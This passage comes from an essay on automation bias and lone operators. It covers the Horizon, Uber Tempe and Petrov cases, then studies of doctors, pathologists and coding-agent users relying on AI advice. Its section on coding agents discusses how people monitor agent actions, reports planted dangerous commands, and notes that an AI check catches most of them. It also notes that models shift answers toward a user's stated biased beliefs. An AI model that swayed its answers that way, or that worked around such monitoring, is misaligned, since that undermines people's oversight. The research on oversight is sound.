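Alan Bates, the lead claimant, had helped develop a computerised till system in an earlier job. He wrote to the Post Office about his shortfalls four times between December 2000 and February 2002. The Post Office ended his contract in 2003, and he believes it did so because he was challenging Horizon's accuracy. Christopher Trousdale, who took over a village branch at 19, knew the auditors would find shortfalls when they came in 2003. He told the inquiry he had hoped they would correct the "system errors".

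Fraser noted that some claimants covered shortfalls with their own money although they did not accept that anything was wrong with their accounting. The older contract made sub-postmasters responsible for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error". A later one made them liable for almost any loss of cash, apart from losses caused by some crimes by outsiders. In practice, the Post Office treated sub-postmasters as responsible for a shortfall unless they could prove otherwise, and it held the data they would need to prove it.

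Suppose a sub-postmaster is certain that a £1,000 shortfall is false, but thinks she has a 5% chance of losing a business worth £100,000 if she refuses to pay it. Refusing would cost her £5,000 on average, so she pays. Because she is paying out of fear of what the Post Office could do to her, her payment doesn't show whether she trusts Horizon.

Guilty pleas are just as hard to interpret, because in the following cases they depended on how the person weighed the risk of prison against a false confession. McDonald admitted theft after her barrister advised that doing so would shorten her sentence. Sami Sabet, who had a degree in electronics engineering and ran three branches, pleaded guilty to fraud on his lawyers' advice and received a suspended sentence. Janine Powell turned down a chance to plead guilty to a lesser charge because she could not accept that she had done anything wrong, and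 she went to prison.

Paying a shortfall is reliance in the broad sense, but someone who checks her records, concludes that Horizon is wrong, and pays only because she would otherwise lose her shop has not over-relied on it.

Some people probably believed Horizon's figures. A sub-postmaster who disciplined an assistant over missing money must have thought the money might be missing. Sometimes it was, since Williams accepts that mistakes by sub-postmasters and their staff caused some shortfalls. The number of people who blamed themselves for false shortfalls is unknown. The lawsuit is a poor guide because anyone who thought the error was her own had little reason to join it, so the roughly 555 claimants probably overrepresent people who suspected Horizon from the start.

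To call the Post Office over-reliant is too kind, although it looks like a better example because it treated Horizon's data as reliable in case after case. An organisation that knows about errors and denies them in public is not complacent in the experimenters' sense. Williams found that a number of Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the first version of Horizon could produce errors. Fraser quotes an internal document from 2014 that recommended reviewing samples of branch data, partly to improve the chance of detecting errors caused by "problems with Horizon".

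The court settled the technical dispute in December 2019 (Fraser, 2019, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*). It found numerous problems with Horizon and ruled for the sub-postmasters, according to Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020, *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*). Green, Donnelly and colleagues were the claimants' barristers, but the Post Office and Fujitsu now accept that many of the shortfalls were false.

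The evidence about individuals varies in strength. In the first trial, the Post Office's lawyers cross-examined all six lead claimants. The people who gave personal accounts to the inquiry faced no such challenge, and Williams made no findings about exactly what happened in each case. The inquiry's remaining five volumes should give more detail. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote in July 2026 that he would publish them together, but that his work on them would take some more months.

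### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the car failed to respond properly.

Unlike a sub-postmaster, Vasquez could get all the independent evidence she needed by looking through the windscreen. She could not see how the software was interpreting the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds in its 2019 report:

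| Seconds before impact | What the software did | Where Vasquez was looking |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Down, towards the centre console |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, after several changes | Down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision, but held back from braking for one second | Up at the road at about this time |
| 0.2 | Began to slow the car and sounded an alert | At the road |

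The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay so that false alarms would not cause violent braking. Uber also had the manufacturer's emergency braking switched off whenever the car was driving itself.

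Vasquez was therefore the main protection against a failure she could detect only by watching the road. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, so it covered roughly 100 metres in the five seconds before she looked up. Police calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped about 13 metres short of Herzberg.

The Uber operator was alone in the car, with no one to consult. Until a few months before the crash, Uber had sent out two people, one to watch the road and one to deal with the computer. Once alone, the operator also had to watch a dashboard screen and mark events for engineers to review. The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator had increased the demands on the first and taken away a safeguard.

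The experiments on pairs give some reason to doubt that a second person would have doubled the attention paid to the road. But Uber's two operators had different jobs, unlike partners who both watch the same readings. A colleague in the next seat would also have noticed where Vasquez was looking. Police who studied the video from inside the car found that she had looked down for nearly seven of the 22 minutes before the crash. Uber's managers seldom checked such recordings.

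The public record contains little about what Vasquez felt. Monotony is a plausible factor, since she knew the route well and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. But she had been glancing down throughout the drive, which looks more like an established habit than a gradual loss of alertness.

Accounts differ on what Vasquez was looking at. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, and police found that it had been streaming a television programme. Vasquez told investigators that she had been watching the car's own screen. Her lawyers later said that she was only listening to the programme and was reading work messages on another device. No trial tested these accounts. If the lawyers were right, her work distracted her. In every account, something competed with the road for her attention, as the manual tasks did in the laboratory studies of complacency.

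It is also unclear how much she trusted the system, even though she relied on it. *The New York Times* reported shortly after the crash that Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona. If that rate applied to her route, she could have expected to intervene about once in the nearly 12 miles that police analysed. Many interventions may have been minor, though, and she may have seen few serious failures on familiar streets.

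The NTSB described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Moray and Inagaki's objection that even an ideal operator will sometimes be looking elsewhere is weaker here than for someone with many instruments to watch, because no sensible schedule for driving in the dark would leave the road unwatched for five seconds at that speed.

In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The NTSB had named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, but it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

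### Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received signals from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, and the usual explanation is that the satellite system had misclassified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

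Most of what we know about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, including one with David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* in 1999 and another with the BBC in 2013. Yuri Votintsev, a Soviet general, separately described the false alarm, so the event is better documented than what Petrov was thinking at the time.

Petrov could see the warnings, which the computer rated as highly reliable, but he could not see a missile or repeat the computer's analysis. Still, he was an engineer who knew the system was new and had flaws, so it was less opaque to him than Horizon was to a sub-postmaster.

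The bunker was full of staff and he had a telephone line to his superiors, so he was not alone in the ordinary sense. According to the BBC interview, other operators told him they had registered no missiles, though his instructions were to rely on the computer. If they were using the same satellites, their evidence was only partly independent. Ground radar was fully independent, but it could detect a missile only after it had risen above the horizon, so the lack of a radar detection in the first minutes was only weak evidence that no missiles had been launched.

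Petrov had no one who could make the judgement for him, but he was only one part of the chain of command. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that one person could not have started or prevented a nuclear war, because retaliation required confirmation from several sources. The Russian government had an interest in making its controls sound safe, but its general point is reasonable. The claim that Petrov saved the world assumes that everyone above him would have accepted the warning.

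He recalled being so frightened that he could hardly move, yet he did not defer to the computer. One person's memory of one night is very little evidence about how anxiety affects reliance.

Petrov gave several reasons for his decision. He thought a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He distrusted the system because the military had rushed it into service, and he was suspicious that the warning had passed so quickly through the many levels of automatic checking. He also told Hoffman that he had "a funny feeling" in his gut.

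His first two reasons did not depend on new evidence from that night. Suppose, using invented figures, that the system detects 95% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 200. Suppose also that only 2% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, whereas half of false alarms would show that few. The chance of a real attack then depends on how likely one seemed before the alarm.

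| Chance of an attack before the alarm | After the alarm | After noticing that there are only five missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 66% | 7% |

An officer who thought an attack very unlikely would doubt the alarm immediately, but one who expected an attack would need the argument about five missiles to doubt it. US-Soviet relations in September 1983 were bad enough that some people did expect an attack. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month, killing all 269 people on board.

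The argument was not foolproof, because a country might begin with a few missiles aimed at the enemy's leaders, and Soviet commanders worried about such an attack. In his BBC interview, Petrov put the chances that the alarm was real at about fifty-fifty. Even at those odds, reporting a false alarm could have been the right choice, because wrongly reporting an attack might have helped start a war. If the attack was real, ground radar would probably have shown this within minutes, though the loss of warning time would have been terrible.

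His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep a proper log of the incident. He said he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

### Information, stakes and blame

| | Sub-postmasters | Vasquez | Petrov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from outside the system | Cash counts and any records they kept, but not the central data | The road ahead | His expectations about a real attack, and later ground radar |
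| Time to judge | Days or weeks | About five seconds | Minutes |
| What an error could cost | Their savings, business and liberty | A stranger's life | A nuclear war, or lost warning of one |
| What happened to the operator | Repayments, dismissal and about 1,000 convictions | A conviction and probation | A reprimand |

The amount of information operators had does not explain who judged well. Vasquez had the best evidence but was not looking at it. Some sub-postmasters investigated extensively, and many who could not prove what had happened still reached the right conclusion about Horizon. Petrov had little evidence from that night, but he knew the system's weaknesses and had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like.

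The cases also differ in whether the operator's judgement could change the outcome. Vasquez could have braked and Petrov could report a false alarm, but a sub-postmaster who correctly rejected Horizon's figure still had to pay it. High stakes also affected them differently, since Petrov feared what would happen if he was wrong, while a sub-postmaster had reason to fear the consequences even when she was right.

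In each case, the person closest to the system was punished or reprimanded. Organisations and their managers fared better, at least at first. Uber faced no criminal charges, and the investigation of Post Office and Fujitsu staff continues. According to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*, police had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution and aimed to send files to prosecutors by early 2028. By then, more than 25 years will have passed since the first wrongful convictions.

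These three cases were chosen because they are famous, so they cannot show how often lone operators judge well or badly. Petrov is famous because he doubted a warning and was right. An officer who doubted a true warning would be remembered very differently, and one who dismissed a false alarm on a quiet night might not be remembered at all. Similarly, nobody investigates when a safety driver looks at her phone for five seconds on an empty road and nothing happens.

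Horizon could have ruined thousands of people while balancing correctly in the great majority of cases, so the scale of the scandal is little guide to how often the system was wrong. At 12 statements a year per branch, sub-postmasters in about 11,600 branches would have produced about 2.8 million statements in 20 years. If 10,000 people each had ten false shortfalls (an invented figure), fewer than 4% of those statements would have been false.

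The cases also don't isolate the effects of being alone. None of these operators spent long periods in solitude. The sub-postmasters faced a powerful organisation as well as an opaque system, and Vasquez was alone in the car but also had a phone that could distract her. Nobody can know how the drive would have gone with a second operator, or what another officer would have done in Petrov's place. Most of the personal accounts also come from people who had something at stake when they gave them, such as compensation, a criminal defence or a reputation.

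## Do these findings hold for people who supervise AI systems alone?

People follow wrong advice from today's AI systems much as Skitka's students followed a faulty cockpit aid. Recent experiments show this in doctors and pathologists, and in one large test, people supervising a coding program approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. None of these studies compared people who worked alone with people who had a colleague.

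A *language model*, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answers questions in ordinary prose that is just as fluent when the answer is wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, this fluency could plausibly make automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it covers tested the idea directly.

AI systems' errors also have no stable pattern, whereas the night operator can learn that her oil controller often fails during start-up. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested three recent models from different companies on questions about small visual details in films. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives, but were often right on the others. A user could hardly have predicted which questions the models would get wrong. Developers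 also replace their models often, so a user's record of past errors may describe a system she no longer has.

A person supervising a language model alone can ask it for its reasons, though these come from the same system as the answer. She can also talk with it. Wiczorek and Meyer suspected that their students treated a simple quality-control aid as a teammate, and people seem more likely to do so with a system that replies in full sentences.

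Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that calibrating trust makes sense only when someone can say which answers are correct. If an engineer asks an AI how to reorganise a large program, there may be no correct answer, and the conversation may change what she wants. Their argument is fair for questions like hers, but it has less force when there is a correct answer, such as whether a command will delete a database. A lone supervisor has more to fear from getting that kind of question wrong.

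### Doctors and faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

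Doctors offered ChatGPT advice with planted errors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where they appeared, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to the medical publication NEJM Clinician, so the loss was probably larger among doctors who read the faulty advice.

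Unlike Skitka's first study, the trial had no group working without the aid, so it can't show whether faulty advice made the doctors perform worse than no advice would have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy well below the unaided level.

Experience reduces over-reliance but doesn't prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

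The people who stand to gain most from AI advice may also be the most exposed to its errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased responses from the model removed much of this benefit.

### Pathologists against the clock

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of time pressure, experience and confidence together. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with predictions from an AI system. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is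 the minimum that one kind of DNA test needs.

In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a pathologist who had been on the correct side of the 25% line when working alone switched to the wrong side, where the AI's prediction also fell. In 29 others, the AI's prediction led the pathologist to correct a mistake. These switches did slightly more harm than good, although the AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average. Without a countdown, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

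The 7% figure could understate or overstate how often wrong AI advice misled pathologists. It is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate was higher when the AI was wrong. But no pathologists repeated the task without the AI for comparison. A pathologist who judges the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes cross the 25% line by chance, so some of the 38 reversals may not have been caused by the AI.

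There were 19 reversals with the countdown and 19 without, so time pressure did not make them more common. Reversals made under pressure missed the truth by 28 points, compared with 19 for the others, but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that people relied on the AI more when hurried. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's prediction and 1 means adopting it, average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

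The study sorted participants into four bands of experience, and reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up. People who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less, as Lee and Moray's model predicts. People who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, but adopting the AI's number may have made them confident, rather than the reverse.

### When the answer comes with sources

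Many AI systems now cite documents to support their answers, which in principle gives a lone user evidence from outside the system that she would otherwise lack. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how 46 physicians in dermatology used such citations. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could revise their own answer.

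Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the physicians' behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought that a source backed the AI:

| | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician switched to the AI's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept their own answer | 92% | 35% |

The bottom row comes from only 48 decisions. Physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may also have read its sources generously, so the citations did not necessarily cause the switch. Still, the study looks directly at how an explanation can persuade a competent person to give up a right answer, even when that person checks.

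Overall, the physicians deferred to the AI too little. The paper's counts imply that the AI alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have done better by accepting every answer. The same was true of the participants in Carragher's face-matching experiment. In both studies, people rejected a good deal of correct advice and accepted some that was wrong.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

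A lone operator who realises she doesn't know what is happening can stop the pump or phone the engineer, but AI advice may keep her from realising it. In five experiments with 3,132 people, Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants six difficult questions about films and let them decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also consult an AI, which was nearly always wrong because the researchers had asked about details that people seldom describe in writing.

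The table shows the results of the fourth experiment. Participants in the paid groups earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and saw a reminder before every question.

| | Declined to answer | Correct | Questions on which they asked the AI, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | – |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 5.3 |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | – |
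| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 4.5 |

When people had access to the AI, paying them made them consult it less and get more answers right. It also made them somewhat more willing to decline to answer, but still far less willing than people without the AI. If the percentages are shares of all six questions, paid participants lost an average of about 36 cents with the AI and 3 cents without it.

In another of the experiments, access to the AI raised unpaid participants' average confidence from about 30 to 76, although their accuracy fell from 28% to 10%. Even when the advice appeared on the screen without people asking for it, the share of questions that unpaid participants declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

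Sensible delegation could still explain these results, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot because the advice was wrong. Participants had no obvious way to tell that the researchers had picked questions on which the AI would fail, and someone whose chatbot is usually right has good reason to answer rather than decline. The experiments do show that people have little protection when a system confidently answers a question outside its competence. The effect of payment also suggests that some participants could have been more careful.

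Another set of experiments from 2026, by Shaw and Nave, makes it harder to excuse everyone who over-relies on AI. They varied the AI's accuracy without telling participants. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted an erring AI became less accurate and more confident, even after it had made errors. Neither payment nor time pressure eliminated this pattern, which Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". They measured whether people's answers were right, but not whether people would have declined to answer.

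### Supervising a coding agent

A *coding agent* is a language model that can run commands and edit files on a computer. An engineer who supervises one may be the only person who sees an action before the agent takes it. The AI company Anthropic makes a widely used coding agent, Claude Code, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. When Anthropic took its first measurements, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could let it act without asking and could interrupt it at any point.

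Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needed no approvals | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (around 750 sessions) |
| Stretches of work that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users approve less often and interrupt more often. Anthropic takes this as a sign that these users have changed how they monitor rather than stopped monitoring.

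That could explain a falling number of approvals, but so could neglect. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and eight of those ten are among the 100 actions that touch live systems. These figures are invented, except that the first engineer catches 14% of harmful actions, which is close to the rate in a test described below.

| What the engineer does | Actions reviewed | Harmful actions stopped |
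|---|---|---|
| Approves each action with a glance | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| Lets the agent run, but studies the 100 actions on live systems and catches 80% of the harmful ones | 100 | 6.4 |
| Lets the agent run and looks away | 0 | 0 |

The second and third engineers give no approvals, so a record of approvals would show no difference between them. The second engineer follows the rule for when a check is worth making better than the first does, because she concentrates her effort where an error is likely and would be serious.

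The rise in interruptions is some evidence that experienced users resemble the second engineer. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, though others happened because the agent was slow or the user wanted to take over. But users who approve every action can object when the agent asks, so they have little need to interrupt. Switching to automatic approval would therefore raise interruptions even if users paid no more attention. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the rest at the start.

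Correcting an agent repeatedly might make users too suspicious of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, had people review a simulated system that located objects in pictures. Those who corrected its boxes by hand trusted it less and thought it less accurate than those who only marked its answers right or wrong, although its accuracy was the same for everyone. The difference disappeared in two further experiments, in which people adjusted lists of words that identified a text's topic, a task with no clearly correct answer. Correcting program code has elements of both tasks, so either result might apply to it.

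### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

Distinguishing neglect from selective monitoring requires planting errors and counting how many of them people catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

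The decline resembles the fall in detection that Parasuraman and colleagues found after about 20 minutes, although here people had practice at saying yes from nearly every earlier request. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Engineers might be more careful with their own data.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's requests. Anthropic suggests that many users click through by reflex. The approval rate alone isn't enough to establish this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Users do reject 39% of the agent's plans. A plan describes the whole job in one place, so a user is likely to have an opinion about it.

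The company published the test while explaining why it was replacing human approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. Independent data are scarce. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines records from Claude Code with productivity measures from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and classifies agents by how long they run and how much people take part. Such records show when a person intervened but not which errors nobody caught.

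### Can an AI be the missing second person?

The automatic check in Anthropic's test is an AI program that reads each command before the agent runs it. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as sessions grew longer. On this narrow task, it was far better than the person at catching dangerous commands.

The testers and the program tended to miss the same commands, probably because some of those commands looked harmless. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the program also blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it missed. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. Together, the testers and the program stopped 89.6%, hardly more than the program alone.

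When an AI gives a second opinion in conversation, the user usually tells it what she thinks, and this can also affect its answer. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports a simulation in which six models diagnosed 1,273 cases from a medical question set. Their accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patient expressed biased beliefs about the illness, but conversation without such beliefs made little difference.

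Suppose the night operator is right about a pump 80% of the time, and a chatbot given the same readings is independently right 90% of the time. If the chatbot agrees with her, the chance that she is right rises to 97%. Now suppose she mentions her own view first, and the chatbot agrees with her in half of the cases where it would otherwise have disagreed. Its agreement now raises the chance that she is right to only 87%, and in every 100 cases it catches 9 of her 20 errors instead of 18. She would feel nearly as reassured as before, because she cannot tell which agreements resulted from her speaking first.

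Asking a different AI may not provide an independent check. The three models that failed on the same film question came from three companies, but developers train models on much of the same public writing, and a detail nobody has written about will be missing from all of it. A user can also give every model the same mistaken description of the problem, as the night operator would if she typed in a reading from a faulty sensor.

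An AI's opinion can still be useful to someone who has no other. *AI Consilium (2026)* describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors received an AI's opinion as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. But doctors using the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone, so the trial gives little support to the idea that each reliably catches the other's errors.

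A colleague can also help in ways that these tests leave out. A second pilot can see that the first is ill, and a second operator can walk across the yard to read the thermometer. A chatbot on the night operator's screen can suggest that the operator go and read it, and this may be the most useful thing the chatbot does.

### Which older findings hold up?

| Older finding | Evidence from current AI |
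|---|---|
| People follow wrong instructions from an aid that is usually right | Strong, from doctors in several experiments |
| Experience reduces this without removing it | Good, from radiologists and pathologists |
| Self-confidence lowers reliance | Weak, from one study of pathologists |
| People catch fewer failures as a session goes on | One large test, by a company with an interest in the result |
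| People miss problems that the system does not announce | Little, because these experiments nearly always displayed an answer or a request |
| People stop checking mainly when other work competes for attention | Not tested in these studies |
| Partners check less than people working alone | Not tested in these studies |

Trust questionnaires are no better at measuring reliance on AI than reliance on older automation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when it was right and not when it was wrong, and concluded that trust ratings do not show this. Twenty of the studies used novices. Researchers recruit professionals more often in medicine, but most randomised evidence there comes from written cases rather than live consultations, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot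 in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

An online experiment does not test the effects of working alone just because its participants may well be alone at their computers. The closest evidence comes from *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany. The trainees said that having few colleagues at hand made language models more useful to them, but also made doctors more likely to accept a suggestion without checking it enough. Three described a case in which an AI's answer had nearly influenced them too much. These are the trainees' impressions, and the study did not measure how often they checked the AI's suggestions.

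None of these studies were designed to measure anxiety either. The closest experiment is still McGuire and Bernkopf's, in which the "AI partner" only picked the next number in a sequence.

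## What protects a lone operator from relying too much

Telling an operator that a system can fail does little by itself. Skitka told students that their aid could make mistakes, and 37 of the 40 who used it remembered this afterwards, but they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. Other measures have worked better in experiments, though each addresses only part of the problem.

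### Letting trainees meet a failure

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience of failure. They trained 23 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, with an aid that detected faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half the students, it also failed to report two of the ten faults during training, and an experimenter told these students how many faults they had caught.

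Everyone then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings requested per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

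The first difference is large but imprecise because the groups were small. The percentages imply 8 of 10 students against 2 of 11. By the second missed fault the groups were nearly equal, presumably because the first missed fault had taught the other group what the training taught. So the training mainly protects against the first failure. The night operator would learn from that failure without the training, but she might lose a turbine.

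Students who trained with faults that the automation missed were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, trainees received wrong diagnoses instead. They then checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when it reported no fault. The night operator therefore needs to practise with a temperature sensor that fails without an alarm and, separately, with a program that reports a failing pump as healthy.

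About one in five of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading needed to reject it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls this *strong* automation bias. In the *weak* kind, people never look at the contrary evidence. Training people to check more can correct only the weak kind.

This training requires a simulator and several hours per trainee. The students took the test straight after training, so nobody knows whether the lesson would last through a year without failures. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures affect how people use an aid more strongly than good experiences do. But an operator may have thousands of good experiences between failures.

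### Taking the task back for a while

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested the effect of briefly interrupting automation. Participants flew a simulator for three 30-minute sessions while an automatic routine monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, all groups were poor at noticing the routine's failures. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. A second group took it over only if they had been monitoring badly. Once the automation resumed, both groups detected significantly more of its failures than before.

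The experiment followed people for at most 40 minutes after the interruption. If the benefit lasted no longer than that, a twelve-hour shift would need about 14 interruptions, or well over two hours of manual work. During the interruption, participants took back the job of watching for faults, not controlling a machine. The nearest equivalent for the night operator is to judge the pumps without the diagnostic program. Working the oil valve by hand would maintain a different skill.

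Pilots face the same problem of fading skill. A report by the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, quotes a 2013 safety alert in which the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when workload is low. The report also describes a 2009 accident in Washington, DC, in which a train driver was driving by hand, against the rules, and more slowly than the automatic system would have. His train stopped on track with a faulty detection circuit. The system stopped detecting the train and sent another into the back of it, killing nine people. The circuit was the underlying fault, but driving by hand also carried a risk, which is a reason to practise manual control when a mistake or a hidden defect would do little harm.

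What triggers the change may also matter. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of automation that shifts work between person and machine. Such systems improved safety-related measures by about 0.3 standard deviations, a modest gain with a plausible range from almost nothing to 0.55. The studies covered many arrangements, including some that took work away from busy people, so this figure does not estimate the effect of the ten-minute interruption. Switching in response to poor performance gave the smallest and least consistent gains, and some operators found it stressful. Switching at a fixed time, or when the operator chooses, would avoid making manual work feel like a punishment.

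### Planting faults

Laboratory researchers know about every failure a participant misses, but managers at a power station can't know about a failure that everyone has missed, so they have to plant failures to measure how well operators check the system. Airports do this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage and then tells screeners whether they caught them.

Planted faults also help to correct an operator's impression that checking is a waste of time, because she hears about every one she misses.

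A manager needs several results before drawing a conclusion about an operator. An operator who catches 80% of faults has an 88% chance of catching at least seven out of ten planted faults, while one who catches only half has a 17% chance. At one planted fault a month, telling them apart even this reliably would take ten months.

The dangerous commands that Anthropic planted in its test of coding agents show how much such a measurement can reveal. But each tester was given only one, so the test could not show whether failing to notice a dangerous command makes people more careful afterward. The improvement between the first and second missed faults in the life-support experiment suggests that it can.

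The main danger of planting faults to test an operator is that she will mistake a real fault for a test. If nine in ten of the discrepancies she finds are planted, she has good reason to suspect that the next one is too. She must therefore treat each one as real until she has reported it, and the system must tell her immediately afterwards if it was a test. A planted fault should change only what she sees, without affecting what the controller does.

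### Recording a judgement first

An operator who sees the program's rating before she listens to a pump may never form an opinion of her own. If she writes down her opinion first, she will at least know when she and the program disagree.

In the earlier dispute over pump 2, the program was right 95% of the time and the operator 90%, and their errors were independent. Over 100 ratings, they would disagree about 14 times, and those disagreements would include 4.5 of the program's five errors. One further check for each disagreement would therefore give her a chance to catch nearly all of the program's errors. But if seeing the program's rating first led her to accept it in half of those cases, she would notice only seven disagreements, which would include about two of its errors.

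Recent experiments show that writing down an answer does not stop people from abandoning it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose 30 written cases, each time giving their own answer before seeing an AI's. When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. So a measure that only lowers people's trust in the system will prevent some errors and cause others.

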